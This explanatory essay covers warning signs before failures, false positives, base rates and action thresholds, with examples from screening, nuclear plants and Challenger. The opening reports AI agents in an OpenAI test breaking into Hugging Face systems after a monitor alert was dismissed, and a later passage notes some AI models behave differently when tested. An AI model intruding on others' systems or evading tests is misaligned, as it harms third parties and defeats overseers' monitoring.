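# Acting on Warning Signs Before a Failure, and the Cost of False Positives

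## Warning signs, failures and the kinds of error

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted responders at OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents in an internal test, and the on-call staff advised that the test run could continue. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in the company's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

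People in many lines of work face the kind of choice those staff faced. A radiologist sees a shadow on a scan, or an engineer finds a leaking seal on a pump that still runs. In each case a warning sign has appeared but the harm has not, and someone has to decide whether to act now or wait. Acting early may prevent the harm. It may also waste money or damage a patient's health without preventing anything, because most warning signs of rare harms are not followed by the harm. Researchers in medicine, engineering and statistics have all studied this decision, but they use some of the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

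### Precursors, failures and lead time

A failure here means the harmful event that an intervention aims to prevent. Anyone who relies on a warning sign has to define the failure before reading the sign, because otherwise almost any later mishap can be counted as the predicted failure. A precursor is an observable sign that tends to come before the failure but is not itself the failure.

Engineers disagree about what "precursor" should cover. The organisers of an American workshop on accident precursors found that some people meant only the events immediately before an accident, while others included cultural shifts inside an organisation and even large events outside it. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* asked participants to keep to events in the accident chain. *Understanding Accident Precursors*, a paper from the same volume, gives the workshop's definition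 as an event, or group of events, without which the accident in a given scenario could not occur. The paper uses a looser definition, a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of a worse situation.

Under the strict definition, a precursor must occur before every accident of some type, so watching for it will never miss one, but it may also occur thousands of times a day with no accident after it. For example, somebody must start the engine before a car can crash, but nobody treats that as a warning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this problem by including a probability in its definition. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events at American nuclear plants by the probability of damage to the reactor core, and a degraded condition counts as a precursor if it raises that probability by at least one in a million. The NRC's entries for 2024 include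 an oil leak from a failed gasket on an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant. Because the threshold is so low, core damage will almost never follow a precursor.

Lead time is the time between a warning and the failure, and an intervention must work within it. In the OpenAI case it was two weeks, from the June alert to the first day of the break-in. Some hospital software predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure only six hours ahead. If a failure takes a day to prevent, even an accurate warning an hour beforehand comes too late.

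Warning signs are also much easier to identify after a failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) appeared on 26 August, when everyone knew about the breach, but the staff who had the alert in June had no breach to connect it to. An investigator who works back from a failure will find the alerts that came before it but miss similar alerts that no failure followed. Judging a warning sign requires counting both.

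### Four outcomes, and an example with numbers

A case, such as a patient, machine or test run, is "heading for failure" if it would end in failure without an intervention, and "harmless" if it would not. A sign either flags a case or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A flag is a true positive if the case is heading for failure and a false positive if it is harmless. The absence of a flag is a false negative, or miss, if the case is heading for failure and a true negative if it is harmless.

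People also commonly use "miss" for a failure that followed a warning nobody acted on, as in the OpenAI case. This kind of miss needs a different remedy, because a better detector doesn't help an organisation that ignores its warnings.

As an invented example, suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are heading for failure, and a warning sign flags 90 of those 100 and 5% of the rest.

| | Heading for failure | Harmless | Total |
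|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Four quantities describe this table:

- The base rate is how common cases heading for failure are before anyone reads the sign: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of cases heading for failure that the sign flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the sign flags: 4,995 out of 99,900, or 5%. Medical writers usually give its complement, specificity, which here is 95%.
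- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really are heading for failure: 90 out of 5,085, or about 1.8%.

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. "The sign catches 90% of failures" sounds very close to "90% of flagged cases will fail", and in this example the second statement is wrong by a factor of about fifty. The harmless group is 999 times as large as the other, so even a small share of it swamps the 90 true positives. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

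positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Putting in 0.001, 0.9 and 0.05 gives 0.0009 / 0.05085, the same 1.8%. If 10,000 of the 100,000 cases were heading for failure instead of 100, the same sign would flag 9,000 of them along with 4,500 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value would then be 67%.

The sign is still useful, because a flag raises the probability of failure almost eighteenfold, to 1.8%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 9,500. But anyone who acts on every flag will act on about 55 harmless cases for each dangerous one, which may be acceptable if acting means a phone call and intolerable if it means surgery.

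### Moving the cut-off

Many warning signs come as a score, and someone chooses the cut-off for flagging a case. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, illustrate the choice with anaemia, which doctors detect by measuring haemoglobin in the blood. In their example, 20 of 100 people are anaemic. Flagging everyone at or below 10 grams per 100 millilitres finds 15 of the 20, but also flags 2 healthy people, who are false positives. Raising the cut-off to 12 grams finds 19, but increases the false positives to 10.

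A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every possible cut-off. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the cut-off is so strict that it flags no cases, to the top right, where it is so lax that it flags them all. A useless sign flags the same share of harmless cases as of cases heading for failure, so its curve is a straight diagonal. The better the sign, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where the sign would flag every case heading for failure and no harmless ones.

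To get a few points from the invented example, suppose the sign is a score, and scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width with centres about 2.93 standard deviations apart. The original cut-off is then the middle one below. The last row is for a different sign, whose centres are 3.5 standard deviations apart.

| Sign and cut-off | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Misses | False positives |
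|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sign, strict | 1% | 73% | 27 | 999 |
| Original sign, middle | 5% | 90% | 10 | 4,995 |
| Original sign, lax | 20% | 98% | 2 | 19,980 |
| Better sign | 2% | 93% | 7 | 1,998 |

Moving from the strict cut-off to the middle one catches 17 more cases heading for failure and adds about 235 false positives for each. Moving from the middle cut-off to the lax one catches 8 more and adds nearly 1,900 for each. Moving the cut-off on the original sign can't reduce both misses and false positives, because cases heading for failure and cases that aren't have overlapping scores, and any cut-off within the overlap misclassifies some of them. The better sign gives fewer misses and fewer false positives than the original sign does at the middle cut-off, because its two groups overlap less.

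More accurate warning signs tend to cost more. Screeners can look for diabetics by testing urine for sugar, which is cheap and disturbs nobody, but Wilson and Jungner point out that this misses large numbers of them. Testing blood from a vein is more accurate, but somebody has to draw, transport and analyse every sample.

The theory behind the curve came from work on radar. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed signal detection theory in the 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) describe the basic problem as one in which an observer receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. The psychologist John Swets took the idea from radar experts of the Second World War, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*.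 He did much to bring the theory into the study of perception and later into medical diagnosis. The theory separates how well an observer can tell signal from noise from how readily the observer reports a signal, which a raw count of errors does not. Two radar operators who are equally good at telling signal from noise can have very different error records if one of them reports every blip.

All this assumes two distinct groups, but sometimes there is only one. Blood pressure and blood sugar seem to vary continuously across a population, with the "diseased" at one end and a much larger borderline group beside them. Wilson and Jungner observe that if doctors define the disease as a reading above some level, everyone above that level has it, so there can be no false positives. This is another reason to define the failure independently of the sign, for example by counting a stroke as the failure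 and a high blood pressure reading only as a precursor.

### When no failure follows

Suppose a sign flags a case, somebody intervenes, and no failure occurs. At least three different histories fit that record.

The flag may have been a false positive: the condition that the sign is supposed to detect was absent.

In overdiagnosis, the condition is present and the detection is correct, but the condition would never have caused harm. *Screening and overdiagnosis* gives the example of a patient whose cancer is found by screening but who dies of something else before it would have produced any symptoms. Earlier detection leaves more time for this to happen, so a longer lead time, otherwise an advantage, also brings more overdiagnosis. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a review from 2025, explains that doctors manage all detected conditions alike because they cannot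 distinguish an overdiagnosed condition from one that would later cause symptoms. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, argues that the core of the problem is that nobody can identify which individual patients were overdiagnosed.

Or the intervention may have worked. The case was heading for failure, and the failure did not come because somebody stopped it.

Confirming the diagnosis helps only with false positives. Suppose the sign in the invented example detects small tumours, and 500 of the 4,995 harmless cases it flags have a tumour that would never grow. Those 500 are overdiagnosed, and the other 4,495 are false positives. A perfect follow-up test for tumours clears the 4,495 and leaves 590 patients with real tumours, of whom 90 are in danger. Telling the 90 from the 500 requires knowledge of how such tumours develop, because further checks would only confirm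 that a tumour is present.

Successful intervention also makes a warning sign look less accurate than it is. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe software that forecasts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors see a high predicted risk and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds. Anyone who then compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the software overestimates the risk. The sign is, in the paper's phrase, a "victim of its own success". Models linked to the best treatments may therefore look the least accurate.

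If, in the original example, people intervene in all 5,085 flagged cases and prevent 80 of the 90 failures, the records will contain 10 failures among the flagged cases and 10 among the rest. An analyst who ignores the interventions will put the positive predictive value at 0.2% instead of 1.8%, and sensitivity at 50% instead of 90%. A manager who sees those figures might well switch the system off, and the 80 failures would then no longer be prevented.

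Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that withholds an artificial-lung treatment from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Those patients die, and the software, retrained on their deaths, predicts even worse survival for later patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model is useless for doctors' decisions if it is well calibrated (its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) both before and after they start using it, because using it has not changed what happens to patients.

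### Wilson and Jungner's criteria

Whether a sign is accurate and whether anyone should go looking for it are separate matters. Medicine has the best-known list of conditions for the second, which J. M. G. Wilson of the British Ministry of Health and G. Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. They had in mind screening, the testing of apparently well people for disease, and proposed ten principles:

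1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Patients with the disease can receive an accepted treatment.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has a latent or early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The population finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops, including the step from latent to declared.
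8. Doctors agree on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding, diagnosing and treating cases is in reasonable proportion to medical spending as a whole.
10. The search for cases continues over time and does not end with one campaign.

Only the fifth and sixth of Wilson and Jungner's ten screening principles concern the test. They thought the second, that there should be an accepted treatment, was perhaps the most important of all, and cited lung cancer as an example. Mass X-ray programmes could find it early, but in at least one survey, patients whose tumours were found that way had little if any better prospect of survival than patients who had waited for symptoms. Under the first principle, the condition had to be an important health problem, but it did not have to be common. Phenylketonuria, a very rare inherited disorder, merited screening because the consequences are so serious unless treatment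 begins very early in life.

They also worried that early treatment would become common before it had been properly tested. Once most doctors believe that it works, a trial that leaves some patients untreated becomes unethical, and beliefs about the treatment pass into what they called "the realm of folklore". In 1968 nobody knew whether treating mildly raised blood pressure did any good, and wide use of the drugs would have made it harder to find out. Until there was evidence of benefit, they saw no case for programmes that alert people in the borderline range, because the alert itself can do harm.

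## Estimating how well a sign predicts a failure

Once a warning sign has appeared, whoever has to decide needs to know how probable the failure now is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a failure are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The rule then takes one multiplication:

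odds of failure after the sign = odds of failure before the sign × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the sign's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. It measures how many times more often the sign appears in cases heading for failure than in harmless ones.

As an invented example, suppose 2% of a factory's pumps fail each year, and a leaking seal appears beforehand on 60% of the pumps that fail and on 10% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio for a leak is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6. Before anyone checks the seal, the odds of failure are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A leak raises them to 6 to 49, a probability of 11%. For a pump with a dry seal, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.9, which lowers the probability of failure to 0.9%.

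A second sign multiplies the odds again. If the leaking pump also vibrates, and vibration has a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds of failure become 30 to 49, a probability of 38%. Multiplying by both ratios is valid only if leaks and vibration occur independently, both among failing pumps and among sound ones. If leaks cause vibration, it counts much of the same evidence twice.

A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1, such as starting the engine before a car crash, doesn't help predict the failure, however reliably it comes first. Even when the ratio is high, a flagged case may be unlikely to fail if the base rate is low. In the 100,000-case example, the sign had a ratio of 18, but a flagged case had less than a 2% chance of failing. Both the base rate and the likelihood ratio are hard to estimate for rare failures.

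### Base rates when failures are rare

If failures are common, the base rate is the share of past cases that failed. For rare failures the count is often zero, but that does not mean the probability is zero. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the probability of failure per trial, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure, which is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> if each trial fails with probability *p*. The limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 1%.

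A record of 300 trials without a failure is consistent with a wide range of base rates, including 1% and one in a million. If a sign with a likelihood ratio of 18 appears on the 301st trial, the probability of failure is 15% if the base rate is 1%, but about 1 in 55,000 if the base rate is one in a million.

The rule of three also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. By January 1986 engineers had data on the booster seals from 23 space shuttle launches, none of which had ended in disaster. The rule gives an upper limit of 13% on the risk of disaster per launch, but only for launches under similar conditions, and the next launch would be much colder.

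For some failures, collecting enough trials would take too long. By the rule of three, an industry with 100 nuclear reactors would have to run them for 300 years without core damage to show that a reactor's chance of core damage is less than 1 in 10,000 per year.

### Building a probability from parts: the nuclear precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, set up in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident, gets around this by dividing an accident into steps. Damage to a reactor core usually requires several things to go wrong together, but each happens often enough on its own for engineers to count. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes the programme's early method, which used diagrams called event trees. A tree begins with an initiating event, such as a loss of power from the grid. It branches at each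 safety function, depending on whether the function works or fails, and each path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core. Analysts estimated the branch probabilities from plant records of how often each function had failed and how many tests and real demands it had faced.

Plants must report certain events by law, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), analysts then alter a computer model of the particular plant to match what happened, allow for actions by which the crew could have recovered, and calculate one of two quantities:

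- If an initiating event occurred, such as an automatic shutdown of the reactor, they treat it as certain and calculate the probability that core damage would follow, given whatever else had broken. This is the conditional core damage probability.
- If equipment was broken but no initiating event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time that it lasted.

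An invented plant illustrates the second calculation. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time, and a 0.5% chance of losing grid power in any three months. If it loses grid power and both generators fail, there is a 5% chance that the crew cannot restore power in time. The normal probability of core damage by this route is 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in ten million. If one generator has been broken for the whole three months, its 2% becomes 100%, and the probability rises to five in a million, an increase of 4.9 in a million. The increase from the real oil leak at FitzPatrick, which counted as a 195-day exposure, was in the same band, between one in a million and ten in a million.

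The NRC calls an event a precursor at a conditional probability of one in a million, "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. The precursor threshold can be higher for initiating events, because the programme compares them with a standard event at the same plant, an unrecoverable loss of two normal means of removing heat. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor and cut some of its safety equipment off from the grid. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the fire a conditional probability of six in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it was not a precursor. A loss of grid power at the South Texas plant that July did count as a precursor, at four in a million.

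Significant precursors are much rarer. The latest in the NRC's 2020 list dates from 2002, when inspectors at Davis-Besse found cracked nozzles, damage to the head of the reactor vessel, and other faults. Their combined figure was 0.6%. The highest figure in the list is 40%, for the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks.

Analysts can also use precursors to estimate the missing base rate. The programme's first report used 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a rate of 2.3 instances of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980–81 was 0.16. Part of the fall came from improvements to the plants, but Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because the screening criteria and the models kept changing.

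The method depends on the quality of its risk models. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events that it could not practically analyse. Sattison notes that if a noteworthy event does not fit anywhere on a risk model, the model may be inadequate. Multiplying the failure probabilities of individual components can also underestimate the risk when one cause can disable several of them. In a test at Turkey Point in 1974, all three emergency feedwater pumps failed to start, two of them because someone had over-tightened the packing. If each pump failed independently 1% of the time, all three would fail together once in a million tests.

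### Looking only at cases that failed

Nobody knows a lake or a fishery well enough to draw its event trees, as engineers can for a reactor, so ecologists have looked for warning signs that do not depend on the details of a particular system. The best-known sign comes from critical slowing down, which can occur as a system nears a tipping point, where it shifts abruptly from one state to another.

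1. A stable system returns to its usual level after a disturbance. A fish population, for example, recovers after a bad winter.
2. As conditions gradually worsen, the forces that restore the system weaken, and each recovery takes longer.
3. Because the system is still recovering from the last disturbance when the next measurement comes, each measurement resembles the one before it more closely. Statisticians call this a rise in autocorrelation.
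4. New disturbances arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, so the effects add up and the system swings more widely. Its variance rises.

In a simple model, a share *a* of any displacement remains at the next measurement, and random shocks of constant size arrive between measurements. The correlation between neighbouring measurements is *a*, and the variance of the measurements is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − *a*²).

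| Share remaining (*a*) | Measurements until half the displacement is gone | Variance, relative to the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, suggested that generic signals may indicate when a wide class of systems, including ecosystems, financial markets and the climate, is approaching a critical threshold. These signals are attractive because an observer needs only a series of measurements. But tipping points are rare and hard to produce deliberately, so researchers often tested the signals on past transitions. For example, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, studied abrupt climate changes in the Earth's distant past.

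Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that such tests can mislead. The fallacy's name comes from the courtroom, and their example is *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California case. An expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, the defendant matched it, and the lower courts convicted. The mistake was to treat the small probability that an innocent person would match as the probability that a person who matched was innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that 24 million people could have committed the crime. The odds of guilt before the match are 1 to 24 million, and the match multiplies them by 12 million, giving 1 to 2, far from proof. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

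Something similar happens with historical collapses. A stable system can collapse by chance, without deteriorating first. This is very unlikely for any one system at any one time, but a researcher who searches a long record for sudden collapses picks out the times when unlikely things happened.

To test whether this matters, Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. They held all conditions constant, so there was no approaching tipping point for a warning signal to detect. Even so, 266 populations collapsed by chance. The researchers measured how steadily variance and autocorrelation had risen before each collapse, using data that ended while the population was still above the fatal size. Many of the collapsed populations showed significantly stronger rises than otherwise identical populations that survived.

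A healthy population is constantly pulled back towards its usual size, so to collapse by chance it has to move away quickly, through several bad steps in a row. Such a run makes neighbouring measurements more alike and the swings wider, as critical slowing down would.

Boettiger and Hastings argue against counting these signals as correct, even though the populations did collapse. They say a collapse was still unlikely when the forecast was made, because the pull back towards normal was strong. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found that unusually large swings bring a rise in variance whether or not a collapse follows. Someone monitoring a population in real time would therefore also get warnings before many swings that did not end in collapse.

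Rising variance before a known collapse is therefore weak evidence that the signal works, though none of this shows that any particular shift in the Earth's climate happened by chance. Researchers who study only collapses can at best estimate the signal's sensitivity. They cannot estimate its false positive rate, which they would need to calculate a likelihood ratio. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments in which researchers keep every case, including those that do not collapse.

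Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, used temperature records from both collapsed and surviving honeybee hives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites had infested five hives, which later collapsed, and beekeepers had treated another five, which survived. The researchers scored each indicator by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing case scores higher than a randomly chosen surviving one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

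| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The signals from critical slowing down did no better than chance, or barely better. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the dying hives, but they also rose in healthy ones. A cruder sign, falling hive temperature, did slightly better. Ten hives are too few to settle the matter, and the paper urges caution about its best figure, but its simulations support the same conclusion. In a model of a colony that does slow down before it collapses, a year of measurements gave no lasting statistically significant signal. Even an idealised record took about four years to give one, and colonies infested with these mites can die within one or two.

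Early warning signals can give false positives and can also miss failures. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of systems that always show the signals even though no transition is coming. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that fairly simple ecological models collapsed without showing the most common signals. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that rising variability preceded every known crash in the financial markets it covers, but that seven other strong rises were not followed by a crash. A study of the crashes alone would have missed those false positives and made the sign look perfect.

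### Leaving out the cases that went well

Leaving out successes can also hide a real warning. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, held a three-hour teleconference about the next morning's launch of *Challenger*. The forecast was 31°F (about −1°C), and they were worried that the cold might stop the O-rings from properly sealing the joints between sections of the booster rockets.

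The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) describe the discussion in the introduction to their reanalysis, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout. The participants had a plot of the number of heat-damaged O-rings against temperature, but it covered only the seven past flights with damage. The points formed a rough U shape, with damage at both cold and warm temperatures, and the group concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

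Some participants disagreed and wanted to wait until the temperature rose above 53°F, because the coldest previous launch, at that temperature, had damaged the most O-rings. Morton Thiokol nevertheless recommended launching and told NASA that the temperature data were "not conclusive". Hot gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke apart.

The 16 flights with no damage contributed most of the information about temperature, but the plot left them out because people felt they contributed none. These flights cluster at the warm end, so including them shows that damage was unusual on warm days and normal on cold ones. The seven flights with damage can show, on their own, how the amount of damage varied with temperature, but not how the chance of damage did. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, concluded that a careful analysis of the flight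 history would have revealed the link between O-ring damage and low temperature.

The U shape was also fragile. Cherry asks whether the group would have seen the link even in the incomplete plot if only one ring, instead of two, had been damaged on the warmest flight with ring damage.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of damage as changing by a constant factor with each degree, to data from 23 flights. They found strong evidence that temperature affected damage. Because a damaged ring is only a precursor, they also estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. It was at least 13% at 31°F, and waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

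These figures are uncertain, mainly because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, and no flight had tested whether the relationship held at that temperature. The statisticians therefore also calculated a distribution for the failure probability at 31°F, with a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%. Even a rough estimate of one in eight, compared with one in fifty after a delay, would have been a strong reason to wait.

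### Hindsight bias

The reanalysis appeared almost four years after the accident, when everyone knew what had failed and why. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Even when the record is complete, knowing the outcome can distort a judgement by changing which parts of the record stand out. The *Challenger* reanalysis is partly protected from this bias because participants had argued about temperature the night before the launch, so the statisticians didn't single it out in hindsight, although they did choose their model after the accident.

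Someone who knows that a hive's colony died can easily see the rising variance in its data as an obvious warning. Proverbio and colleagues guarded against this by using only the measurements available by each date to calculate the indicators for that date. Organisations can do much the same with human judgements. If staff write down a probability and their reasons when a warning arrives, a later reviewer can judge what they knew at the time. The reviewer can also read the file mixed in with files from cases that ended well, without being told how any of them ended.

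Analysts can also fool themselves by choosing their methods after seeing the data. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* points out that results for critical slowing down depend heavily on choices such as how long a stretch of data to use at a time, yet many studies report only one combination. An analyst who tries enough combinations will find one that seems to predict a collapse that has already happened.

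### When the thing observed can adapt

Some subjects, unlike a lake, change their behavior in response to measurement. People who file false insurance claims may do so once they learn which claims the insurer investigates, and some AI models behave differently when tested.

Suppose a sign flags 90% of false claims and 5% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. Fraudsters then learn what triggers it, and it flags only 10% of false claims but still 5% of honest ones. The ratio drops to 2. The absence of a flag used to cut the odds of fraud by about 90%, and now cuts them by only about 5%. Old records will still give a ratio of 18, because they come from before the fraudsters learned.

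The same problem arises when the evidence comes from people it could embarrass. Nuclear plant operators, for example, have a reason not to report faults at their plants. Sattison credits the near-complete reporting in the United States to severe penalties and to the Commission's inspectors, who work permanently at each plant and would readily notice an omission. Without such checks, a fall in reported precursors may only mean that people have stopped reporting them.

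A sign's sensitivity has to be measured on subjects who know about the sign and want to avoid showing it. The sign will stay more sensitive if these subjects can't tell when anyone is looking for it, or can avoid showing it only by giving up the harmful behaviour.

### A checklist for a proposed precursor

Proverbio and colleagues ask three things of a warning signal: whether the system can produce it, whether the available measurements can reveal it, and whether it improves prediction. With the other problems above, that gives eight questions:

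1. What exactly is the failure, and did someone define it before reading the sign?
2. Is there a reason to expect this sign before this kind of failure?
3. Can the available measurements reveal it early enough to act?
4. How often does it appear in cases that ended well, and does the data include them all?
5. Where does the base rate come from? If there have been no failures, what upper limit does 3/*n* give, and were the past trials like this one?
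6. What is the probability of failure after multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, at both the low and the high end of the plausible base rates?
7. Did the analysts fix their method and cut-off before they knew the outcomes, and has anyone tried the sign on new cases?
8. Could the person or system under observation know about the sign and gain by hiding it?

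## Setting the point at which to act

Whether a 1.8% chance of failure is high enough to act on depends on how much the intervention costs, how much the failure costs and how often the intervention works. Together these give the action threshold, the probability of failure above which intervening is better than waiting.

### Deriving the threshold

*C* is the cost of intervening, *L* is the loss from the failure, *e* is the share of failures the intervention prevents, and *p* is the probability of failure without an intervention. *C* and *L* must be in the same units, such as money or days of illness, and *C* includes any harm the intervention does to a case that would not have failed.

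- Waiting costs *pL* on average.
- Intervening costs *C* every time, plus an average of *p*(1 − *e*)*L* for the failures that happen anyway.

Intervening is cheaper on average if *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* is less than *pL*, which is the same as

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

In the invented example with 100,000 cases, the sign flagged 5,085, of which 90 were heading for failure. Suppose each failure costs 500 and the intervention prevents half of them. Intervening in every flagged case then prevents 45 failures and saves 22,500. Whether that is worth doing depends on *C*:

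| Cost of each intervention | Action threshold | Cost of 5,085 interventions | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 10,170 | 22,500 | 12,330 |
| 5 | 2% | 25,425 | 22,500 | −2,925 |

About 98% of the warnings are false in both rows. Acting on them is still worthwhile at a cost of 2, because the share of true warnings, 1.8%, is above the threshold, but not at a cost of 5.

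A more effective intervention lowers the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a side effect just as harmful. Only patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack should take it. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

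### The same rule in medicine and weather forecasting

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a threshold for medical treatment, which is the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) derives it from the harms of two mistakes. The harm of over-treating is how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who doesn't need it, and the harm of under-treating is how much worse off a patient who needs treatment is without it. If under-treating is *r* times as harmful as over-treating, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*).

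This is the same rule as *C*/(*eL*). In a harmless case, intervening costs *C* and waiting costs nothing, so over-treating costs *C*. In a case heading for failure, waiting costs *L* and intervening costs *C* + (1 − *e*)*L* on average, so under-treating costs *eL* − *C*. The ratio of the under-treating cost to the over-treating cost is therefore *r* = *eL*/*C* − 1, which makes 1/(1 + *r*) equal to *C*/(*eL*). If *C* is 2 and *eL* is 250, under-treating costs 248 and over-treating costs 2, so *r* is 124 and the threshold is 1/125, or 0.8%.

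Doctors often can't put numbers on all these costs. Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest using the probability *p* to calculate how many times as bad as over-treating under-treating must be to justify acting. This ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*. In one of their cases, a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if under-treating her is at least 16 times as bad as over-treating her. They judge that it isn't, and recommend watching and waiting. For a flagged case in the invented example, under-treating has to be about 55 times as bad. It is 124 times as bad at an intervention cost of 2, so acting is worthwhile, but only 49 times as bad at a cost of 5, so acting isn't.

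Weather forecasters use a simpler version called the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023) credits to Thompson in 1952. Users should prepare for bad weather when its probability exceeds *C*/*L*. The model omits *e* because it assumes that preparing prevents the whole loss. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that if the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, only people whose *C*/*L* is below 10% should take precautions. A forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no warning has to pick one threshold for everyone, and it will be wrong for many.

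Forecasters also use the model to grade forecasts. In *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers extreme rain, a forecast's relative economic value is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it does no better than always or never acting, whichever the base rate favors. In the invented example, never acting costs 25,000 in preventable losses. A perfect sign would flag only the 100 dangerous cases, at a cost of 200. The actual sign costs 12,670, made up of 10,170 in interventions and 2,500 in preventable losses from its 10 misses. It therefore saves 12,330 of a possible 24,800, a value of 0.50. If each intervention cost 5 instead of 2, the value would be −0.12, and ignoring the sign would be better.

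### Using the right probability

The threshold applies to the probability of failure, which can be much lower than the probability of the condition that the sign detects. In the tumour example, 11.6% of the flagged patients had a tumour but only 1.8% were in danger. Comparing 11.6% with a threshold of 0.8% would greatly overstate the benefit of acting.

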